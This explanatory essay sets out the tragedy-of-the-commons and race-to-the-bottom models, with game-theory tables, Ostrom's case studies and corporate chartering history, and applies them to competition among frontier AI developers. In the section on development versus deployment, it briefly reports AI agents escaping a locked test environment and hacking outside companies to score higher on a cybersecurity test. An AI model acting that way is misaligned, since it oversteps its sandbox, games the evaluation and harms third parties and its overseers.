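# The tragedy of the commons and the race to the bottom: the classic models and how far they fit frontier AI

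## What do the two models say?

The tragedy of the commons and the race to the bottom are long-used social science models of how people who each act sensibly can reach a result that none of them wanted. In a tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared resource gains from using more of it, but all of them share the damage, so together they overuse it. In a race to the bottom, rival governments or firms lower their standards in turn to avoid losing to each other, and end up with lower standards than any of them wanted. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use both models to explain why companies that warn about the dangers of their own products keep building them quickly.

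### Overuse and undercutting

Suppose ten families fish one lake. If a family casts an extra net, it catches fish worth 100 more, but the net thins the stock and reduces later catches across the lake by 300 in total. The family bears a tenth of that loss, 30, so it gains 70 overall. The same is true for every other family. But if all ten cast an extra net, each gains 100 and loses 300, 30 for each of the ten nets, which leaves each family 200 worse off than if none had.

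The best-known version, from the ecologist Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), replaces the fish with cattle on an imagined pasture open to all. The arithmetic is the same, because the herdsman keeps the whole gain from one more animal while the loss is "commonized" among all the herdsmen, in the wording of Econlib, an economics reference site.

Economists call the 270 that falls on the other nine families an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. The lake is a common-pool resource, which means it is hard to exclude users and one user's take leaves less for the rest. A television broadcast is not a common-pool resource because, although it is hard to exclude viewers, one more viewer uses nothing up. The example also assumes open access, which means anyone may fish without rules. If the ten families owned and managed the lake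 together, it would still be a common-pool resource, but they could agree to limit the nets.

A race to the bottom can start between two courier companies in one town that both give their drivers proper rest breaks. One company cuts the breaks, delivers sooner and wins customers. The other cuts its breaks to win them back. The customers end up divided much as before, but the drivers are tired and both companies have more crashes to pay for. Neither can restore the breaks alone without losing business again. Rivals copy each other in any competitive market, and the public often gains from it. The copying becomes a race to the bottom when the rivals give up something they would have preferred to keep.

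In a tragedy of the commons, people damage something they share, while in a race to the bottom they give up a standard to avoid losing to a rival. A fishing family that ignores its neighbours' losses when deciding how much to fish will cast the extra net even if it wishes them well and does not care whether it catches more than they do. The courier company would lose its reason for cutting breaks if its customers could not switch to a rival. The remedies differ too, since the lake needs a limit on the total catch and the couriers need a minimum break length. Both problems can occur at once, as when fishing crews skip safety checks to reach a shrinking stock before anyone else.

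"Race to the bottom" is also the name of two separate arguments. The first is about regulatory competition, in which governments set rules partly to attract or keep firms that could move. For example, a shipowner can register a vessel in a country with light labour laws, so a country that wants the registration fees has a reason to loosen its laws further. The second is about firms that take less care in order to beat competitors, as the couriers did. Managers in the second case fear losing customers, while legislators in the first fear losing firms but also answer to voters, who may like the rules.

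A law that sets minimum rest breaks ends the race between couriers inside one country, but it may start a race between countries if couriers can relocate. In AI, competition between governments is likewise distinct from competition between firms. Evidence that states weaken their AI laws to attract data centres does not show that companies shorten their safety tests to launch before rivals, or vice versa.

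### Three games with the same two choices

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe such problems precisely. In the tables below, players A and B each choose between "careful" and "rush" without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better.

In these models, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can therefore persist even when its outcome is bad.

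**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B careful | B rush |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rush** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Rushing is therefore the dominant strategy for A and, since the table is symmetric, for B. In the only Nash equilibrium, both rush and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma after a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

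The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) points out that the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs. A would rush even if A were certain that B would be careful, so a sincere promise from B would not change A's choice.

**Stag hunt**

| | B careful | B rush |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rush** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

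Here each player does best by matching the other. Being careful against a careful player yields 4 rather than 3, and rushing against a rusher yields 2 rather than 1. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both players are careful and one where both rush. Both players prefer the careful one. Economists call this kind of game a coordination game. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

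A's best choice now depends on what A expects B to do. With these payoffs, A does better on average by being careful if A thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. If the lone rusher's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure. Both being careful is still an equilibrium and still the outcome both players prefer, but reaching it takes more trust. Adding players makes this harder. Suppose the good outcome requires all of five players to be careful. If one of them thinks each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of being careful, that player should put the chance that all four will be careful at one in sixteen.

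**Chicken**

| | B careful | B rush |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A rush** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. The best reply to a careful player is to rush (4 against 3), but the best reply to a rusher is to be careful (2 against 1), because a collision is the worst result. In each of the two equilibria, one player rushes and the other gives way. *Social Dilemmas*, an online textbook chapter, gives a gentler example in which parents are asked to bring refreshments to a school party. Each would rather somebody else did it, but would bring everything rather than have no party.

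Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each player in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to rush, so both rush one time in four. The game also rewards stubbornness, because if one player can show that they have already committed to rushing, the other player's best response is to yield.

The three tables use the same four numbers. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma makes the payoff from shared care slightly higher than the payoff from rushing alone, which gives the stag hunt. Swapping the 1 and the 2 instead makes rushing together worse than being left behind, which gives chicken. Each swap changes the problem the players have to solve. Players in a stag hunt need assurance about each other, and players in chicken have to settle who gives way. In a prisoner's dilemma assurance is useless, and something has to alter the payoffs. With the numbers above, a penalty of 1.5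 on anyone who rushes would make being careful dominant. A lone rusher would get 2.5, less than the 3 from shared care, and two rushers would get 0.5 each, less than the 1 from being careful alone. The players must expect the penalty to be imposed, so someone must be able to detect the rushing.

Textbooks often treat the commons as a prisoner's dilemma with more players. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* puts the dilemma at the root of problems with fisheries, rangelands and the climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious and classes Hardin's pasture as only a "mild" prisoner's dilemma, on one simple reading where each herdsman either grazes a cow or keeps it off the pasture. Grazing never earns him less than staying off, and everyone prefers an empty pasture to a ruined one. But an empty pasture wastes grass, and the herdsmen's total income peaks well before all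 of them stay away. The temptation to graze also grows as more of the others hold back, because the grass is better. A rule that rewards restraint can therefore lead to too little grazing, which is easy to overlook when thinking only of the two-player table.

All three tables also describe a single meeting between two players with two options, while real rivals meet repeatedly. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this does not show that defecting would be irrational in a game played once. A table shows each player's incentive in one round, which is not enough to forecast what the players will do over years.

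### Frontier developers, and what they might race to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A race could speed up both development, which covers designing, training and testing a model, and deployment, which means putting it to use, most visibly by releasing it to customers. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the podcast behind 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, separated the two by pointing out that the companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

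The distinction matters because harm can come before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This happened during development, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied.

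A company's internal use of its own model, especially to help build the next one, falls between the two. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for that purpose. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and, separately, delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks.

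People apply the two models to frontier AI because the developers describe their own position in much the same terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text, in which the signatories describe each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause. The pressure they describe is that of a race, and the commons model is relevant because a disaster caused by one developer's model would also harm its rivals and the public, much as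 the extra net reduces the catch for everyone on the lake.

The models also imply that if holding back alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, somebody has to bind everyone. Amodei drew this conclusion in November 2026, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, because large developers can absorb the costs and start-ups cannot. His objection is to the remedy, which can serve the interests of the developers proposing it even if they face a real dilemma.

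Some people who use these models are not careful about which one they mean. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on labour markets and AI governance, defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions, one of which distinguishes it from simple coordination problems. This condition seems to exclude the stag hunt, so anyone who applies the definition to AI must first show that developers are not in a stag hunt.

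Axios called the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", on the grounds that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in the stag hunt. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that all the others had slowed down, which the description leaves out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he thinks pacing is "in everyone's interest", which is consistent with either game.

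## Where does the tragedy of the commons come from, and when is it avoided?

The claim that nobody can protect a shared resource by holding back alone is older than the essay that gave the tragedy of the commons its name. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that what is common to the greatest number has "the least care bestowed upon it". He was arguing against Plato's proposal that the rulers of a city hold property and families in common. Aristotle thought shared property would be neglected because each owner leaves the upkeep to the rest, but he did not describe a user who gains by taking more.

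William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, described that user in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833). He began by asking, in a passage quoted by The Land, a British magazine on land rights, why the cattle on a common are "so puny and stunted" and the ground so much barer than the fenced fields beside it. Lloyd answered that a farmer who adds cattle to his own full field gains nothing, because the new animals eat what his other animals would have eaten. If he adds them to a common, most of what they eat would otherwise have gone to other people's cattle. Both kinds of land have what Lloyd called a "point of saturation", past which no prudent owner adds an animal, but that point comes at a larger herd on the common.

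Lloyd used the cattle to illustrate his explanation of why poor labourers had large families. He argued that each couple's children pushed down wages for every labourer, so the couple felt little of the effect themselves.

### How far the herd overshoots

A small model shows where Lloyd's two saturation points lie. Suppose that keeping an animal costs nothing and that each animal yields 120 minus the total number of animals on the pasture. Ten animals yield 110 each, and a hundred yield 20 each, so N animals yield N × (120 − N) in total.

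A sole owner wants the highest total yield. Each new animal adds its own yield but lowers the yield of every animal already there by 1. The 60th animal adds 60 and lowers the others' combined yield by 59, so the owner gains 1. The 61st adds 59 and lowers the others' combined yield by 60, so the owner loses 1. The best herd is therefore 60 animals, which yield 60 each and 3,600 in total.

Now suppose two herders share the pasture, starting with 30 animals each. If one of them adds an animal, it yields 59, but every other animal yields 1 less. That herder loses 30 on the animals they already had, for a net gain of 29. The neighbour also loses 30, but the first herder ignores that loss. Both have reason to keep adding animals until each owns 40. A 41st animal would yield 39 but reduce the yield from its owner's other animals by 40, so neither herder gains by changing their own herd alone. This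 is a Nash equilibrium, and its 80 animals yield 40 each, or 3,200 in total.

The same reasoning covers any number of herders. A herder stops adding animals when the yield per animal has fallen to the number of animals they own, because one more would then reduce the yield of the herder's other animals by as much as it added. If n identical herders own h animals each, the yield per animal is 120 − nh, so they stop when h = 120 − nh, which gives h = 120/(n + 1). The total herd is then 120n/(n + 1), and the total yield is 14,400n/(n + 1)².

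| Herders | Animals each | Total herd | Yield per animal | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 |
| 119 | 1 | 119 | 1 | 119 |

As the number of herders grows without limit, the herd approaches 120 animals and the total yield approaches zero. But two herders lose only a ninth of what the pasture could yield, and five lose four-ninths. In this model, a small group wastes some of the yield rather than ruining the pasture, and that case is more relevant to an industry with a handful of leading companies.

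Suppose one of the two herders holds back alone, cutting their herd from 40 animals to 30. The grass improves, and the other herder now does best with 45 animals instead of 40. This expansion undoes half of the cut, so the total herd falls by only 5. The restrained herder's income drops from 1,600 to 1,350, while the neighbour's rises from 1,600 to 2,025. Because each herder's best number depends on the other's, neither has a dominant strategy, unlike the players in the two-choice prisoner's dilemma.

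### Gordon's fishery

The economist H. Scott Gordon turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of fishing in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He argued that most of what people called overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the income from a resource beyond the cost of the labour and equipment needed to work it.

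Adding a cost of 20 per animal to the pasture model illustrates his point. A sole owner would now keep 50 animals and make a profit of 2,500. If anyone may bring animals, newcomers keep arriving until an animal yields only what it costs, which happens at 100 animals. The pasture still yields 2,000, but the herders spend 2,000 to get it, so nobody earns any rent even though the grass still feeds 100 animals.

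Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, treats Gordon's theory as a better account of the problem than Hardin's. He points out that, under that theory, users can waste the whole value of a resource without exhausting it, by spending money on faster boats or on reaching the best spot first. Gordon used this to explain why fishermen "are not wealthy" despite the riches of the sea. The complete loss of this value, or rent, assumes that all fishers have the same costs. Later economists showed that when costs differ, fishers with lower costs keep some of the value.

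Karpoff also found an earlier and blunter statement of the problem in a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon by two US government biologists. Whatever fish one canner spares for spawning, they wrote, his competitors "will thankfully accept and place in cans". They thought canners would cooperate to preserve the fish if they could lease or own fishing rights that lost value when the stock declined. The economist Anthony Scott similarly argued in 1955 that a single owner of the whole fishery would have a strong reason to stop before overfishing, because the owner would bear the full loss and could keep others out.

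### What Hardin added

Hardin published his essay in *Science* in December 1968 and opened it with the nuclear arms race. Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two former US government science advisers, had written in 1964 that both sides were gaining military power while losing security, and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that needs only new science or engineering and no change in people's values or morality. He argued that population growth has no technical solution either, since a finite world can support only a finite number of people, however good its farming.

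Hardin's herdsman compares a gain of nearly +1 from another animal with his share of the loss, a fraction of −1, and concludes that he should add one, then another, "without limit". This arithmetic has two problems. First, Lloyd had already seen that even a common has a saturation point, and in the model above every herder stops at a definite number. Second, if the whole group loses only 1 from an animal, that loss cancels the owner's gain of 1 and the group breaks even. The tragedy requires the damage to exceed the gain, as it does from the 61st animal onwards.

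Hardin thought a real pasture might work well for centuries because war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and cattle down. The tragedy would begin once society became stable. He saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the commons instead of taking something useful out. He argued that private property helps prevent overuse but makes pollution worse, because a factory owner on a riverbank thinks he has a right to muddy the water. Since nobody can fence the air or a flowing river, he wanted laws or taxes to make dumping waste more expensive than treating it.

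Hardin did not think that appeals to conscience could prevent the overuse of a commons. Parents who respond to a plea for small families will have fewer children than parents who ignore it, and if children take after their parents, each generation will contain fewer people who respond. He added that the person making such a plea will openly condemn you if you refuse and secretly think you a fool if you comply. The argument about parents depends on inheritance, so it does not apply directly to fishing crews or companies.

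Hardin's later encyclopedia entry on Econlib gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on inheritance. In a commons full of angels, one "nonangel" gains an advantage, and some of the angels, seeing that they are losing, grab their share too. Unlike the herdsman in Hardin's 1968 essay, who adds an animal whatever the others do, these angels would hold back if everyone else did, as in a stag hunt. Reliable assurance that the others will hold back could therefore keep them from taking more.

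In 1968, Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as the remedy, meaning coercion that most of the people affected have accepted. His examples were mild. A city uses parking meters and fines to make shoppers share its parking spaces, and a state makes taxes compulsory because voluntary taxes would benefit people without a conscience.

Hardin's real subject was population, and he applied this remedy to births. The essay ends by urging people to give up the "freedom to breed". Karpoff answers that a growing population is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commons problem, since two fishers with open access are enough to cause some waste. The later fall in birth rates also weakens Hardin's argument. United Nations estimates put births per woman at about five worldwide when he wrote and at a little over two now, and in most countries the fall happened without coercion. Parents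 also bear a large part of the cost of raising their own children, whereas a herder who adds a cow to an open pasture shares the damage with all the other herders.

Hardin's politics have drawn heavy criticism. In 1974 he argued for "lifeboat ethics", under which rich countries would stop food aid and close their borders to the poor. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation, classes him as a white nationalist. In the 1968 essay itself, he wrote that people "biologically more fit" to hold property and power should legally inherit more of it. These are good reasons to distrust his conclusions about people, but not the reasoning about herds and fish, which Lloyd and Gordon had worked out before him.

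### Open access is not common property

Hardin's pasture and Gordon's sea are both open to everyone. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *Common Property as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that economists had been using "common property" for resources like these, which nobody governs. In Roman, German and English law, common property belongs to a definite group that governs it, and whose members have equal rights to use it and can exclude everyone else. Fish on the high seas, by contrast, belong to nobody until someone catches them.

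The confusion arises easily because fisheries and village pastures are physically alike. Both are common-pool resources. *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* distinguishes these from other resources by how hard it is to exclude people and how much one person's use leaves for others. Neither property determines who owns a resource or what rules its users follow.

European villages had many such rules, according to Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop. Villages set the dates when grazing began and ended according to the grass, and allowed animals on the common only in daylight. Owners needed enough feed of their own to keep their animals at night and through the winter. Where better farming produced so much winter feed that the common might get too many animals, villagers assigned quotas, which the English called stints. One household's stint might be a horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese.

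This differs from Hardin's explanation of why the old commons lasted. If disease and war had kept the herds small, villagers would have had little use for quotas. They introduced quotas when the number of animals was about to rise, so they were responding to the pressure that Hardin thought would ruin them. But a written rule does not show that people obeyed it, and Lloyd thought he could see the damage on the commons of his own day.

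Enclosure was the long process by which landowners turned England's shared land into private farms. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop attribute it to the profits that lords could make from wool and to changes in farming that broke up the old open-field system, not to overgrazing. The political scientist Susan Cox argued in *No Tragedy on the Commons* (1985) that villagers had regulated their commons closely and that the commons declined for other reasons, including abuses by wealthy landowners. The economist Carl Dahlman went further in *The Open Field System and Beyond* (1980), explaining shared grazing as an efficient arrangement for its time, since large flocks needed more land in one piece than any one villager owned.

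Dividing a commons into private plots sometimes made things worse. In parts of western Germany and Switzerland, villagers split some common forests into private woodlots when timber became profitable and kept others whole. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that the undivided forests became some of the best examples of modern forestry, while the private lots were mostly too small to manage well and deteriorated until governments stepped in. They do not say how many forests they compared or why some villages divided theirs, so the example shows only that private ownership does not always help.

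By 1990 there was enough evidence for a wider review. In *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, David Feeny, Fikret Berkes and colleagues distinguished open access from private, communal and state ownership. They found cases of success and failure under all three kinds of ownership. They concluded that Hardin's argument describes open access fairly well but leaves out users' ability to exclude outsiders and make rules for themselves.

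Hardin accepted part of this. In a 1998 *Science* article, reproduced by The Garrett Hardin Society, he called the omission of the word "unmanaged" the "weightiest mistake" of his original essay. He now held that a managed commons might succeed or fail, but that an unmanaged one would be ruined once people used it heavily enough. The correction makes his claim much easier to defend, but it does not explain when people who share a resource will manage it.

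### Ostrom's villages, fishers and water companies

Gordon spent most of his career at Indiana University, and the biographical entry *H. Scott Gordon* credits his 1954 article with inspiring three younger colleagues there, Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker. Ostrom, a political scientist, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on the commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she argued that social scientists had taken the prisoner's dilemma too literally. The prisoners cannot change their situation, because the police set the terms and keep them apart, but people who share a meadow can talk, watch each other and change the rules. She collected cases from several countries to find out when people do this.

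Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, has owned summer pastures in common for centuries. A rule dating from 1517 forbids any villager to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed over the winter. Since hay came from private meadows, the rule tied each family's share of the pasture to its meadows, which neighbours could see and no family could expand quickly. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not get grazing rights with it. The official who enforced the limit kept half of the fines, so he had a reason to count the cows.

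In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. After about ten years of experimenting, they settled on a rotation. Each September they listed the licensed fishers and the usable sites, spaced so that a net at one site would not block fish from reaching the next, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved one site east every day from September to January, then one site west every day until May, so all of them got an equal chance at the migrating fish. The fishers could easily enforce the rotation, because anyone who took a good site out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was.

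The most modern of Ostrom's successful cases involves cities and water companies that pumped from the Raymond Basin, an underground reservoir near Los Angeles. They were pumping more than rain could replace, and each had a legal reason to continue because its past pumping helped establish its future rights. Pasadena sued the others in 1937. The court asked a state agency to measure the basin and everyone's use of it, which gave the parties a shared set of facts. Almost all of them then wrote an agreement to cut their pumping proportionally, and the court imposed it on the one company that refused to sign.

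Rotation failed at Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, because the number of nets kept growing, whereas Alanya rotated turns among a fixed list of boats. Mawelle's villagers took turns casting large nets from the beach, which shared out the good positions fairly, but a family could get more turns by paying for another net. A law allowed officials to cap the number of nets, but well-connected owners persuaded them to register more. The village ended up with far more nets than it needed to catch the same fish, and the earnings from each net fell. This is Gordon's result, with the rent spent on extra nets.

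From the cases that had lasted, Ostrom drew eight design principles:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more to the upkeep.
3. Most of the people whom the rules bind can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
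5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work inside larger ones, each handling what suits its scale.

Ostrom argued that penalties can start small and still work because most users are willing to comply if they believe that most others do. An offender who gets a light fine learns that someone is watching, and everyone else sees that they are not being fools by complying. The users' situation is again closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma.

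In the cases she classed as clear failures, users had at most three of the eight principles in place. But she derived the principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew, so those cases could not also test them. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás tried to test them in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They gathered 91 studies that had evaluated the principles directly or indirectly, and coded how far the evidence in each supported them. A principle gained support if it was present where management had succeeded or absent where management had failed.

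They found good support overall and recommended splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundaries of the group from those of the resource. Some researchers had criticised the requirement for clear boundaries, because herders in dry regions survive by negotiating access to each other's land when the rains fail. The review makes it unlikely that Ostrom had just picked villages that fit her principles. It cannot show that a failing group would recover if it adopted them, because groups whose members already trust each other may be better both at writing rules and at not overusing the resource.

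### Experiments with talk and fines

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the people. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups of eight students play a game with the same structure as the pasture. In every round, each player divided 25 tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one, whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. The group would earn the most by putting 36 tokens in total into the shared investment. Purely self-interested players would put in 64 and collect just under 40% of the possible gain, the same share that the formula above gives for eight herders.

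The experimenters then varied what the players could do. Some groups could talk face to face, either once or before every round. In others, a player could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on someone else. Some groups talked once and then chose whether to allow fines. The table shows how much of the possible gain the groups collected on average, before and after subtracting fees and fines.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | After fees and fines |
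|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Without talk or fines, the players did even worse than the theory of self-interest predicts. Talking helped a great deal. It didn't change anyone's payoffs, and nobody could enforce a promise, but many players kept their promises anyway. Groups that could fine but not talk ended up worse off than groups that could do neither, after subtracting the cost of the fines, partly because a few players used fines for revenge.

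The 90% in the last row needs some caution. Only a few groups were in that position, and they chose the fines themselves, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players were also students with modest sums at stake, equal numbers of tokens, and a group small enough to sit in one room. Even there, temptation made a difference. Groups that talked repeatedly came close to the maximum when each player had only 10 tokens, which limited the damage one person could do.

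### When self-government breaks down

In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern listed five conditions that make self-government easier: people can easily monitor the resource and its use; the resource, the technology and the society around it change at a moderate pace; users meet often; they can keep outsiders out with little effort; and they themselves support enforcement. They added that few real settings meet all of these conditions.

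Many groups have failed because they were open to newcomers, who can catch the fish that existing members leave, as at Mawelle. Restraint is also harder to sustain in larger groups. In the herd model, each user bears a smaller share of the damage as the number of users grows, and in practice larger groups find it harder to meet and to notice cheating. Pumpers in the Mojave Desert tried to copy the water agreements near Los Angeles, but they had to cover a much larger area with more varied interests, and their effort collapsed.

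Rules that worked for generations can fail when conditions change quickly. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop describe hunting societies that kept their resources in balance with closed seasons, taboos and habits of sharing, and then depleted them after contact with outside markets. Some hunters wanted goods they could get only by trade. In other places colonial governments demanded taxes in cash, which people could raise only by taking more than they needed for themselves. The old rules had worked partly because people had little to gain from a surplus.

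A group can govern itself only while its strongest member prefers the rules to what he could take without them. In continental Europe, feudal lords helped protect common forests while they wanted them mainly for hunting. When timber became valuable, the villagers' rights to graze animals and gather wood got in the lords' way, and the lords set about removing those rights. Peasants with secure rights became landless workers, which Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop call the true "tragedy of the commons".

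Government control does not guarantee that a shared resource will be protected. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles, which gave it control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland, and it set annual quotas. But its scientists overestimated the stock and ministers were reluctant to cut jobs. The cod collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

Governments have done better with catch shares, which combine a limit on the total catch with a guaranteed portion for each fisher, much as the biologists in Alaska had wanted. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), by Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham, compared 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which used catch shares. By 2003 the fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Governments did not assign the shares at random, and some may have chosen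 fisheries that were already easier to manage, but Costello and his colleagues found a similar benefit when they tried to correct for this.

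## Where does the race-to-the-bottom argument come from?

The race-to-the-bottom argument is about people who can choose whose rules to obey, unlike fishers, who have to follow a government's catch shares if they fish in its waters. It began with American companies, which can incorporate (register as legal entities) in any state, wherever they do business. The chosen state's law then governs relations between managers and shareholders. The state collects fees in return, so it can earn money from companies that never build anything there.

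### "Not of diligence, but of laxity"

Justice Louis Brandeis gave a famous early account of this competition in his partial dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). In 1931 Florida had passed a law to protect independent shops from chains. Every shop paid a yearly licence fee, which rose with the number of shops under one owner. A hundred independent shops would pay $5 each, while a chain of a hundred shops in several counties would pay $33.65 per shop on average. The Court accepted the rising fees but struck down the extra charge for chains with shops in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld the whole law. He argued that a state may refuse to let corporations trade within its borders, so it may also decide how much to charge them for permission.

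Brandeis then reviewed how corporations had grown so large. American states had long kept them small. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890, and companies generally could not own shares in other companies. Brandeis described what followed as a race "not of diligence, but of laxity." Smaller states that wanted incorporation fees dropped their limits, and companies incorporated there instead. According to Brandeis, the leading industrial states then gave up their own limits because they had become futile, not because anyone had decided they were wrong.

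New Jersey attracted many of these companies. New York loosened its law in 1890 to stop the losses, but companies kept leaving. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter (the document that creates a company) for General Electric because he expected it to go to New Jersey otherwise. In the first seven months of 1899, 1,336 companies incorporated in New Jersey. The seven largest trusts (giant business combinations) of 1904 all had New Jersey charters.

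On this account, New York gave up limits it would have preferred to keep, as the race-to-the-bottom model predicts. But Brandeis offers stronger evidence that the state was under pressure than that it wanted to keep the limits. In 1899 New York's comptroller complained about large corporations that had their real headquarters in the state and a nominal office elsewhere. New York might have raised its limits even without that pressure, since its own businesses also wanted to grow.

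New Jersey fits the model less well, because it had little reason to regret the race. It collected the fees, while customers and competitors across the country bore most of whatever harm the trusts did. It lost its lead after 1913, when reforms under Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its corporate law and companies turned to Delaware, which had copied the earlier, looser version.

### Cary's attack on Delaware

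By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated in Delaware. In a 1974 article, William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, set out to explain why. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) traces his argument. Company business brought in about a quarter of Delaware's revenue, so the state could not afford to lose it. Managers, not shareholders, decide where a company incorporates. Cary concluded that Delaware's legislature and courts favoured managers at shareholders' expense, and that any state hoping to compete would have to do the same.

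He called this a "race for the bottom". Most of his evidence came from Delaware court decisions that he thought too favorable to managers. He also pointed out that Delaware let companies cover the legal costs of their directors and officers more generously than New York did. He proposed federal minimum protections for shareholders that would apply wherever a company incorporated.

### Winter's reply

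Ralph Winter, then a law professor, answered in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If a company earns 10 per share each year and investors want a 10% return, they will pay 100 for a share. But if the company incorporates in a state whose law lets managers take 1 of that 10 for themselves, a share earns its owner only 9 and is worth only 90. To raise 9 million, the company now has to sell 100,000 shares instead of 90,000. Its capital costs more than that of competitors under better laws, so it is harder for the company to match their prices.

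The low share price also puts the managers' jobs at risk. Somebody could buy the company for a little over 90 a share, dismiss the managers and reincorporate in a state with better law, where the shares would be worth 100. Managers who foresee this will choose a state whose law investors like, and states that want incorporation fees will write such laws. Winter therefore expected the competition to improve company law over time.

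The argument depends on investors noticing differences between state laws and adjusting what they pay for shares. It is also weaker for a company that funds its growth from profits and seldom sells new shares. Managers can also ask legislatures to protect them from takeovers, and they did so successfully in many states in the 1980s. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that competition serves shareholders worst on matters like takeovers, where managers have much to lose.

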